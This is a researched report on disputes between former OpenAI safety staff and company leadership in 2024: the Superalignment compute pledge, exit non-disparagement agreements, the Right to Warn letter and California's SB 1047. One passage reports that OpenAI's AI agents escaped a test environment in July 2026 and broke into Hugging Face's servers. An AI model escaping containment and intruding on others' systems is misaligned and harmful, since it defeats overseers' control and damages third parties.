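# Former OpenAI safety staff and OpenAI's leadership on regulation and oversight in 2024

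## Jan Leike's resignation and the dispute over safety resources, May 2024

Between May and October 2024, several people who had worked on safety or policy at OpenAI left and publicly criticised the company. Some said that it could not oversee itself and that governments had to step in. Jan Leike, the first of them to resign, instead criticised how OpenAI divided its attention and computing power between safety research and products, which started a dispute over one specific promise.

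### OpenAI and its board

OpenAI began in late 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The company defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a definition the former employee William Saunders quoted to the US Senate in *Written Testimony* (2024). Building such systems takes enormous computing power. Greg Brockman, a co-founder and OpenAI's president, recalled in a May 2024 post that the founders had raised far less as a nonprofit than they needed, and so proposed a for-profit structure "in service of the mission". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted that post and most of the month's other public statements in *OpenAI: Exodus*.

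The nonprofit's board was supposed to oversee the for-profit business and put the mission ahead of investors. To do that, it needed executives to keep it informed. In November 2023 the directors fired Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Natasha McCauley, one of those directors, later described the board's worries in testimony as resistance to oversight, lies, and concerns from senior staff. Employees rebelled. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director who had voted for the firing, said he regretted his part, and Altman soon had his job back. Three of the four directors who had voted him out lost their seats, as Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan noted in a 2024 letter to Altman.

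McCauley testified as part of Elon Musk's case in his lawsuit against OpenAI, and the jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). Her account is one side's, but nobody disputes that the board used its power to remove the chief executive in November 2023 and could not keep him from returning.

### The Superalignment team and the 20% pledge

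Alignment is research on making AI systems do what their developers intend. In 2023 the main method was to have people rate a model's answers and train the model towards the ones they preferred, which depends on the raters being able to tell good answers from bad. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever wrote that people would not be able to do this reliably for systems much smarter than themselves, so existing methods would fail where failure was most dangerous. They gave a new team, which they would co-lead, four years to solve the core technical problems.

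The plan was to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it at very large scale. This required using AI to help people judge work too hard for them to judge alone, searching the resulting model for bad behaviour and for signs of problems in its internal workings, and deliberately training misaligned models to see whether the tests caught them. All of this uses a lot of compute, meaning time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike said at the time that this was "not a small amount" (AIwire, *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI*, 2023).

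Much of the later dispute depends on how the commitment was worded. OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, which excluded anything it secured later. If its capacity grew tenfold by 2027, the pledged amount would be 2% of the total. Zack Stein-Perlman, a commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes, made much the same point and wondered why people thought the commitment was a big one. OpenAI also gave no schedule for providing the compute within the four years. It was slightly unclear about who would receive it, too. In the opening lines, OpenAI commits the compute to the new team's effort, but in a later paragraph it promises the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and adds that many teams would contribute.

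### What Leike said

Hetzner (2024) reported in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* that Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May 2024 and Leike followed within hours. Leike at first posted only that he had resigned. He explained why in a thread on X on 17 May.

Leike began his thread by writing that he had joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world for safety research, but had disagreed with its leadership over "core priorities" for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. He did not cite a particular decision as the cause, and Mowshowitz noted that he never named Altman in the thread.

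Leike thought OpenAI should put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models: keeping them secure from theft, monitoring them, making them robust against attempts to make them misbehave, aligning them, and studying their effects on society. He was not convinced that the company was on course to get these things right.

Leike then wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and was sometimes "struggling for compute". This claim was more modest than the version that soon circulated, because he did not mention the 20% or accuse anyone of breaking a promise.

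Newspapers picked up Leike's broader claim that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He dated this to "the past years", so he was not blaming the events of November 2023 alone. This claim is the hardest of his to check because he gave no example of a skipped process or a product released too early.

In his resignation thread, Leike criticised OpenAI's internal priorities but did not call for legislation or appeal to a regulator or to Congress. He wrote that OpenAI "must become a safety-first AGI company" and called on its employees to make it one. One could argue that a company whose head of alignment cannot get chips needs outside supervision, but Leike did not make that argument, and citing his resignation as a call for regulation goes beyond what he said.

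### Did the team get its compute?

Four days later, Jeremy Kahn (2024) published the most detailed contemporary investigation of the resource claim, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. About six people familiar with the team's work told him that the team never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It drew on the ordinary budget, which the company reset every quarter. Between resets, researchers could request extra "flex" capacity, but senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Kahn's sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

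Five of the sources said that the team's access to resources got worse after the failed attempt to remove Altman. Sutskever, the only person on the team with enough standing to argue for its share, stopped working at the company then. One source disagreed about the timing and said the shortage went back to the team's first days. If that source is right, the boardroom fight explains much less of the shortage, though the complaint becomes more serious.

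Kahn's sources were anonymous and probably sympathetic to the team, and Kahn published no usage figures. Their statements also don't establish that OpenAI broke its word. One of them told Kahn that nobody ever explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or a little in each of the first three years and most of it in the fourth. "Nothing close to 20%" rules out only the first reading. Under the second, about 4% by May 2024 would have been on schedule, and under the third, OpenAI could not have been in breach before 2027.

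That generous defence doesn't help the company much. A research group can always use more chips, so refused requests prove little by themselves. But OpenAI had publicly presented this team as a priority, and managers refused its requests while its whole budget was far below the advertised figure and nobody would say what that figure meant. Saunders, a former member of the team, gave a similar account under his own name in September 2024. He told senators that both heads of the team and many of its most important researchers had resigned after a struggle for resources. He had left in February, so he cannot have seen the last three months from inside.

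In a July 2024 letter, which Senator Schatz's office published, a group of senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that it would, and NDTV reported his reply along with a similar post by Altman. Kwon wrote that OpenAI had always intended the 20% for safety efforts across the company, not for one team. The 2023 announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI said there that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, and it described work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as additional. Counting that work towards the 20% would go well beyond what the announcement promised.

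### The leadership's reply

Altman first conceded, "He's right we have a lot more to do", in a post reproduced in the forum thread *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*. He and Brockman followed with a longer note on 18 May, which Neowin printed in full in *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*.

They first defended OpenAI's record, saying it had told the world about the risks of AGI, called early for international governance of it (Altman's 2023 appeals for regulation come up again in the fight over California's SB 1047), and put a great deal of work into releasing GPT-4 safely. They agreed that the future would be harder than the past. They said they did not yet know when coming systems would meet their safety bar, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines". Because there was no proven playbook, they said, the company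 would learn from close testing and tight feedback as it built and released each model.

In their note, Altman and Brockman did not mention compute, the 20% commitment, or whether Leike's team had trouble getting the compute it was promised, though this was the one checkable claim in his thread. They instead described a different view of how safety research should proceed. Leike and Sutskever had argued in 2023 that methods that worked on current models would stop working on much smarter ones, so someone had to prepare in advance. Altman and Brockman emphasized learning from each model in turn. Both views can be reasonable, and they did promise research on "different timescales", but a company that leans towards the second view will tend to consider a team preparing in advance less urgent when it allocates chips.

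By then OpenAI had disbanded the team, telling its remaining members, about 25 people, that they would be moved elsewhere in the company. Kahn places this after Leike's resignation, but OpenAI said in Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) that it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research and had started doing so "weeks ago". Aaron Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was more open to the change than most commentators, but he also thought critics had good reason to be sceptical.

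On 28 May the board set up a Safety and Security Committee with 90 days to produce recommendations. OpenAI (2024) listed its leaders as the directors Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. The committee could only advise the full board, and Altman, whose priorities were in question, was helping to write the advice. OpenAI fixed both problems in September. Fortune (2024) reported that the new version, led by the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter and without Altman, could delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns. On paper, this gave the committee real power, which was more than Leike had asked for.

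### Who left, and who did not complain

The usual figure for the departures comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports his estimate that about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained by late August. "It's not been like a coordinated thing", he told Goldman; people were "individually giving up". OpenAI did not give Goldman a different figure. Its spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and welcomed rigorous debate.

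The figure is one former employee's estimate, and he decided who counted as AGI safety staff. Kokotajlo also said that he could not speak for everyone's reasons. Some of those who left did not choose to. OpenAI fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April over alleged leaks. Some members of the old team stayed at the company in other groups where they could do similar work. The figure is decent evidence that OpenAI lost a large part of a small field's expertise within months, but it is an unreliable count of people who shared Leike's complaint, as John Schulman's case shows.

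Goldman's list of departures includes Schulman, a co-founder who, according to Futurism, had taken over the lead safety role after Leike. In August he left for Anthropic, a rival AI company. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival Anthropic* (2024) quotes his farewell: "I'm not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI." He added that company leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area". Schulman was well placed to know, but he was also describing an effort he had just been running, and he did not discuss what had happened to Leike's requests. Sutskever was warmer still, writing in May that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Friendly farewells from that month are somewhat weaker evidence, because OpenAI's exit agreements, the subject of the next dispute, threatened the equity of departing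 staff who criticised the company.

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist on a two-year academic leave at OpenAI, belonged to the Superalignment team. He was a contractor with no equity and, as far as he knew, no agreement that stopped him from criticising the company, so his account does not need to be discounted on those grounds. In *Openness on OpenAI*, he wrote that he had never found a "smoke-filled room" where people laughed at those who took safety seriously, and that his colleagues were "dead serious" about the mission. He admitted that he had mostly met safety-minded people. In the comments, he added that the people he had talked to who had left saw the leadership's motives much as he did, and less darkly than one of his harsher readers did.

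Aaronson's evidence is about the executives' sincerity, but Leike had not accused anyone of insincerity. Executives can believe in the mission and still give computing power to the next product instead of alignment research. Aaronson said it was fair to ask whether good intentions survive bad incentives and what share of compute alignment should get, but he did not know the answers.

The former staff who spoke out were a self-selected group. They had joined a safety team because they already thought the danger was grave, and they later became unhappy enough to leave and talk. Contented colleagues had little reason to post anything, while some unhappy ones had money at stake and kept quiet, so the bias runs in both directions. Nobody can estimate from the public statements what proportion of OpenAI's staff distrusted Altman. But a few honest witnesses are enough to establish whether managers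 refused a team's requests for chips, even if the team was not typical of the company. The evidence for Leike's account of those refusals is good, but his wider verdict on the company's culture is the judgement of an informed person who had lost an argument there.

Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May 2024, in a role similar to his old one. OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which advised on how to prepare for AGI, lasted until that autumn. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on the team, testified for Musk's side in May 2026. She said the company offered the team's members other jobs, but she saw none that would let her continue the work she cared about. She told the jury it would be difficult to achieve OpenAI's mission "without that kind of work being done".

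## The exit agreements and the right to criticise OpenAI, May to July 2024

On 17 May 2024, the day Leike explained his resignation, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned (Piper 2024, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*). Her report offered one reason why so few of Leike's former colleagues had said anything. On 22 May Vox published her second report along with the documents, which carried the signatures of Altman, Kwon and other executives.

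### How the agreements worked

Many OpenAI employees expected to earn more from equity than from salary. Equity vests on a schedule, and employees generally assume that the company cannot take back vested equity, just as it cannot take back past pay. Under the incorporation papers of the holding company that handled OpenAI's equity, a former employee who did not sign a "general release" within 60 days lost all of their equity, vested or not.

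A general release is usually a promise not to sue, so someone who noticed that clause on joining OpenAI would probably have thought little of it. But the release that OpenAI sent them when they left also included a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and a promise of secrecy so broad that even admitting the agreement existed was a breach. The penalty for a breach was the same as for refusing to sign, so people who signed and kept their equity could still lose it years later if they criticised the company or disclosed the agreement.

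OpenAI gave them nothing new for signing, and the agreement listed the equity they already owned as the payment. A contract normally needs each side to give something up, so a court might well have refused to enforce this one. But an employee would have needed a lawyer to find that out, and OpenAI left little time to consult one. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week, a representative replied that the company required a signature within the seven days. Another employee asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Piper that threatening vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

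Most people signed the exit agreements. When one person refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped telling him that it could cancel his equity and told him instead that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. Because OpenAI is a private company, its staff can generally sell their equity only when it organises a tender offer and lets them take part.

An invented example shows how little difference the change made. Suppose a researcher leaves with 1,000 vested units, and buyers in the next tender offer will pay $2,000 for each. If she signs, she can sell for $2 million. If she refuses and OpenAI cancels the units, her freedom to criticise the company costs her $2 million. Suppose instead that OpenAI lets her keep the units but shuts her out of every tender offer. She still owns $2 million on paper, but she can sell only if the company some day lists on a stock exchange.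 If she puts the chance of that at one in four and expects the same price, the units are worth about $500,000 to her, and speaking freely costs her $1.5 million. If she needs the money for a house within five years, the cost is the full $2 million. A rising share price doesn't help her much, because it also raises what she would get by signing.

OpenAI could also carry out the threat about tender offers and still truthfully say it had never taken anyone's vested equity.

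### Who knew about the clauses

In its first reply to Piper, OpenAI said that it had never cancelled any current or former employee's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign the exit agreements. When she asked whether this was a change of policy, a spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality." Altman made the same claim on 18 May, but admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, which he said should never have been there. "i did not know this was happening and i should have", he wrote. In a message leaked to Vox, Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019, that his team had caught it about a month earlier, and that he was to blame for its not being caught sooner.

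OpenAI may well never have cancelled anyone's vested equity, but it hardly needed to as long as people gave in to the threat. Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, refused to sign. His 60 days cannot have run out by 18 May, so Altman's statement was accurate about him too, but he could not have learned from it what OpenAI had planned for June.

The executives' signatures are harder to explain. Altman signed the holding company's incorporation papers on 10 April 2023, and all three signatures on the page were his. Those papers included the 60-day rule. They also let OpenAI reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero, at its "sole and absolute discretion", and decide who could sell in a tender offer. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, signed a separation letter under which the recipient had to sign a release "within 60 days in order to retain" vested units. Brad Lightcap,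 the chief operating officer, signed the secret agreement. His signature was on papers of this kind as late as 29 April 2024. By Kwon's own dating, the company had probably noticed the problem before then.

Altman therefore formally approved a power to cancel vested equity thirteen months before he said he hadn't known. We don't know whether he read the clauses. Chief executives sign many long documents drafted by lawyers, and "this" in his post could refer to how staff were using the power rather than to its existence. But a careful lawyer would point out such an unusual clause to a client. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the documents without Altman's knowledge, and the company didn't answer directly. Kwon's position is weaker than Altman's, because the threat in his letter was a single plain sentence.

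Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in a sworn declaration in April 2025, which accompanied a brief from twelve former employees who wanted to be heard in Musk's lawsuit. According to Futurism, Markov described a staff meeting at which Altman denied knowing about the clause, shortly before Vox published the papers with his signature. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Markov's conclusion that Altman was "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees". Markov was working for Anthropic by then, which is a reason for some caution. But a large part of his savings was in OpenAI equity, whose value a win for Musk could have reduced. OpenAI did not comment directly on what he said about Altman.

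Markov is useful as a witness to Altman's denial, but he seems to have inferred that it was false from the same signatures as everyone else, so his declaration adds less than its language suggests. The trial did not settle the matter either. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned Altman in May 2026 about whether he had a history of being "deceptive" in business, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. But Musk was suing over OpenAI's turn to profit, and KTVU reported that the winning defence argued he had supported a for-profit arm and then sued too late. A jury could accept that argument without forming a view on the exit agreements.

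Altman may have been careless or he may have lied, and the public evidence doesn't show which. Even carelessness would cast doubt on OpenAI's ability to oversee itself, because the clause was in use for about five years and departing staff were still receiving it weeks before a reporter exposed it.

### What OpenAI changed

By the evening of 22 May, OpenAI had promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from the ones they had signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". It then wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled their vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo, who had been ready to give up what Piper called a huge sum of money, therefore kept his equity.

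The exception covers agreements in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. Senior people who negotiated their own exits might have such an agreement, but a junior researcher given a standard form would not. The senior people's criticism would also be the most informative. The number of these agreements is not public, and if they contain the same secrecy clause, the people bound by them may not be free to say so.

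OpenAI was also slower to give up its control over tender offers. Its spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", which did not answer the question about people who refused to sign. Piper wanted a promise that OpenAI would not exclude anyone for refusing to sign or for criticising it. In June, CNBC reported that the company would let current and former staff take part in tender offers on equal terms. This was a real concession, but former employees with unsold equity still had to trust OpenAI to keep the policy.

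### The Right to Warn letter

In a statement on 4 June, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *OpenAI #8*, Kokotajlo said he had joined OpenAI expecting it to invest much more in safety research as its systems became more capable, but it "never made this pivot". Leike had said something similar, but Kokotajlo also complained that there was "little to no oversight over this technology" and that the public was relying on companies to govern themselves while profit pushed them to move fast.

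The same day, he and twelve others published an open letter, soon known as the Right to Warn letter. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind. The four who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of DeepMind signed under his own name and said he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers. He thought any company trying to build AGI should have to earn the public's trust, and that protecting employees who speak up was a first step.

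The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the abilities and dangers of their systems that outsiders do not, and have only weak duties to share it with governments. They did not trust "bespoke structures of corporate governance", such as OpenAI's nonprofit board, to overcome the financial incentive to avoid oversight. That leaves employees to raise concerns, but confidentiality agreements keep them quiet. Whistleblower laws offer little help because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts. If a company releases a model that its own staff consider dangerous, and no law forbids the release, an employee who reports it may have no protection.

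The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

- They would not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
- They would set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
- They would support a culture of open criticism, in which staff could also take concerns to the public as long as they protected trade secrets.
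- They would not retaliate against staff who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

These are requests to companies. The signatories blamed the problem on the lack of effective government oversight, but they did not propose a law in the letter, so it is not evidence that all thirteen supported any particular regulation.

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, told them they were making a serious error. He agreed that public discussion of the risks was critically important and that most risky professions end up with some kind of whistleblower protection. But he objected to the principle on confidential information, which he thought would give safety staff "carte blanche to make disclosures at will". He argued that disclosures from a leading AI lab could themselves be dangerous. He also argued that the letter threatened an understanding that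 had served everyone well, under which lab leaders let their staff worry about catastrophe in public and staff kept the company's secrets in return.

"At will" overstates what the letter asks for. The signatories accept that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if the company has one. But they also say that staff may go to the public until such a process exists, and they don't say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. In practice the employee would decide, and Achiam was right to find that alarming. Mowshowitz, who is usually much harsher on OpenAI, also thought this principle asked a lot and was not obviously a good idea. Achiam's account of the understanding may describe how OpenAI treated people while they worked there, but it doesn't fit how the company treated those who left. Until that May, they had to give up all criticism of OpenAI, including criticism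 that revealed no secrets.

In Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, Casey Newton warned that readers hoping for dramatic allegations would be disappointed. The only specific allegation he found in the *New York Times* article accompanying the letter was Kokotajlo's claim that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it at the time, but later conceded to the *Times* that it had run small tests of an early version without prior review by the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Newton allowed that confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges seemed thin. That is plausible, but the charges would seem just as thin if the signatories had nothing specific to report. The letter makes a good case for protecting people who disclose dangers, but it offers little evidence about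 which dangers OpenAI was hiding.

The signatories had some grounds for fearing retaliation. OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, and he gave his side in a podcast interview that Mowshowitz summarises. He said that after a serious security incident he sent the board a memo about the company's weak defences against espionage, and that the personnel department gave him an official warning for it. He described the alleged leak as a planning document that he had shared with outside researchers for comment after removing the confidential parts. He also said OpenAI had told him that the memo was why he was being fired rather than just warned. OpenAI later denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal, and outsiders cannot check which account is right.

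### The complaint to the securities regulator and the senators' questions

In July 2024 a group of whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate OpenAI's agreements with its staff. Existing US securities rules forbid companies from hindering anyone who reports possible violations to the SEC, and whistleblowers can receive rewards for some successful tips. In a letter to the SEC that Senator Chuck Grassley's office gave to reporters, the group alleged that OpenAI's agreements made staff give up their right to those rewards and get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers.

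The second part of that answer did not address the complaint, because a ban on criticism and a duty to ask permission before talking to a regulator are different clauses. The complaint was narrower than the Right to Warn letter and legally stronger, but it could help only with conduct that securities law covers, such as misleading investors. Even if the SEC upheld it in full, it would not help an employee worried about a dangerous but lawful model.

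Later that month, in the letter that also raised the 20% pledge, the senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would stop enforcing permanent non-disparagement agreements. They also asked him to remove any other provision it could use to punish critics, and gave exclusion from tender offers as an example. Altman replied on X that in May the company had "voided" the non-disparagement terms for current and former employees, along with its right to cancel vested equity. He said being able to raise concerns was especially crucial for OpenAI. In that post, he did not mention tender offers or the exception for mutual agreements.

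### What protection staff have now

OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline for staff in 2024. That October it published its policy on raising concerns, which describes how to report problems internally and recognises employees' right to go to government agencies. Publishing the policy lets outsiders hold the company to it. The hotline falls short of what the Right to Warn signatories had asked for, because the company runs it and no independent body receives the reports.

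Grassley and several colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and the Senate referred it to committee. The bill directly addresses the letter's complaint about existing law by protecting employees who report a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if no other law forbids the conduct. Employees could report to regulators, to Congress or to their own managers, and an employer could not make them sign the protection away. The bill would not protect someone who went straight to a newspaper. Saunders asked the Senate for similar legal protection in September 2024, and California's SB 53 now provides some at the state level.

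In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported the dismissals on 2 October. A week later, OpenAI said it had "parted ways" with the three after an investigation found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", but it did not say what information it meant. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, quotes this statement and OpenAI's claim that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

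In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak said he was told that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI open to monitoring, and according to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The researchers also wrote that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety, a fear also reported in *Fired OpenAI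 safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026).

Without the messages themselves, outsiders can't tell whether the employees, however sincere about safety, mishandled confidential material or OpenAI enforced a genuine rule selectively against people it found troublesome. The three could say all this in public, under their own names, within days of losing their jobs, which is a clear change since 2024. The dispute is now about confidentiality, which is where Achiam drew the line, but he was worried about employees who publish secrets on their own judgement. Korbak says he lost his job over conversations with METR, an evaluator that OpenAI had invited in. Even the AI Whistleblower Protection Act might not have helped him, because METR is not a regulator, a member of Congress or his manager.

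## The letters for and against California's SB 1047, August and September 2024

The Right to Warn signatories had asked AI companies to make voluntary commitments. In August 2024 two of them, the former OpenAI employees Saunders and Kokotajlo, asked California to impose requirements by law. The legislature was about to hold its final votes on SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have put safety duties on the developers of the most expensive AI models. On 21 August OpenAI sent Wiener a letter, signed by Kwon, opposing the bill. Saunders and Kokotajlo replied the next day in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), addressed to Governor Gavin Newsom and the legislature's leaders. They wrote that they were "disappointed but not surprised" by the company's position.

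### What the bill would have required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing. In 2024 the two thresholds were close together. If a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and training keeps it 40% busy, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, which cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. At $1 an hour the same run would cost about $70 million and the bill would not apply. Anyone who adapted an existing covered model came under the bill only if they spent more than $10 million on further training, so the bill left out nearly all start-ups and university labs.

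The bill dealt only with "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be crimes if a person did them; and other harms of similar gravity.

SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm, what safeguards it would use and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it. The public would have received a redacted copy, and the attorney general could have requested the full one. The shutdown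 duty covered only models under the developer's control, so a company that had given its model away would not have had to shut down other people's copies.

Under the bill, the developer had to test the model before release and keep the results, and could not release it if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The developer also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

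The attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. Wiener had softened this part in mid-August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, lists every change. Developers would now face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Wiener also dropped a planned new regulator and replaced a duty of "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If that compute cost $200 million, the maximums would be $20 million and $60 million, plus damages.

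Under the bill, developers could not stop employees from reporting to the attorney general or the state's labor commissioner, or punish them for it, if the employees had reasonable cause to think that the company was breaking the bill's rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The second ground applied to models of any size. It also applied when nobody had broken a law, a gap in existing protections that the Right to Warn signatories had complained about. The bill gave the same protection to contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks, but it did not protect employees who went to the press. The Markup (2024) reported that an Assembly committee had recommended stronger whistleblower clauses in June, shortly after the Right to Warn letter and Vox's reports on the exit agreements. Former OpenAI staff had therefore probably influenced the bill before these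 two endorsed it.

### Federal or state rules

Kwon mainly argued that frontier models raise questions of national security, which belong to the federal government. Federal agencies employ the experts on weapons of mass destruction, he wrote, and states that competed for those people would spread scarce talent too thin. He also warned of a "patchwork of state laws". Saunders and Kokotajlo replied that Congress was unwilling to pass meaningful AI regulation, and that if it ever did, it could override California's law. Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter, but said that by OpenAI's reasoning California would never have passed its data privacy law.

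Kwon was right about where the expertise is. But the bill depended less on state experts than he implied, because developers would run the tests themselves and would have to consider guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute. The bill also would not apply where federal law preempted it. His argument is a good reason for Congress to act and for California to defer to federal law once it has, but a poor reason to have no binding rules in the meantime. His argument about a patchwork of state laws was stronger. A press release from Scott Wiener's office, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, shows that by September 2026 New York and Illinois had frontier safety laws as well as California. But the states acted because Congress had not, and Congress still had not passed a law on frontier models by December 2026.

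Kwon also argued that federal efforts were already under way. He cited President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, companies' voluntary commitments to the White House, and three bills that OpenAI supported. One would have given the AI Safety Institute formal backing from Congress, another would have widened access to research computing, and the third was about AI education. Saunders and Kokotajlo called all this "woefully inadequate" because none of it protected whistleblowers or kept a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe.

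They were slightly unfair to the executive order, which did require developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. But nothing on Kwon's list could stop a model's release. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the Congress then in session passed none of the three bills. Nobody could be sure of either outcome in August 2024, but a presidential election was less than three months away, and a new president can revoke an executive order in a day.

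Democrats on the House Science Committee had a better objection than Kwon's. They wrote to the Assembly's speaker that the standards and tests SB 1047 relied on were "significantly underdeveloped". If nobody can test reliably for dangerous abilities, a legal duty to test may produce mostly paperwork. OpenAI could hardly have made this argument, because it had already promised to do such testing.

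### Promises OpenAI had already made

Saunders and Kokotajlo argued that OpenAI had "largely agreed" to the bill's requirements in its commitments to the White House and at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. They said the main difference was that the bill would require companies to show the public that they were keeping these commitments, and hold them accountable if they weren't. Kwon cited the same commitments as evidence that federal policy was working.

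OpenAI's history supports the former employees' argument, since its 20% compute pledge was also voluntary and outsiders could not enforce it. But the bill went further than "largely" suggests. The White House and Seoul commitments did not include yearly compliance audits, 72-hour incident reports, or a court deciding after a disaster whether the company had taken reasonable care. An executive could sincerely intend to test every model and still object to those terms.

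Kwon did not make that objection. Wiener emphasized this in his reply, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), saying that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". This is nearly right. Kwon mentioned the safety protocols, the attorney general's powers and a proposed state Board of Frontier Models, but he objected to a state running the system, not to what it would require of developers. Wiener went too far in treating the letter as an apparent admission that the core provisions were "reasonable and implementable", because Kwon had not discussed whether they were.

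Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, had raised specific concerns, requested changes and won some of them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, although Fortune (2024) reported that the company was still wary of overly broad enforcement and reporting requirements. Saunders and Kokotajlo cited Anthropic's approach as the constructive alternative, though they disagreed with some of the changes it had requested. The comparison weakens OpenAI's position, because Anthropic was building the same kind of model in the same city and called the compliance burden "feasible". If OpenAI disagreed, it could have named the clauses it could not accept.

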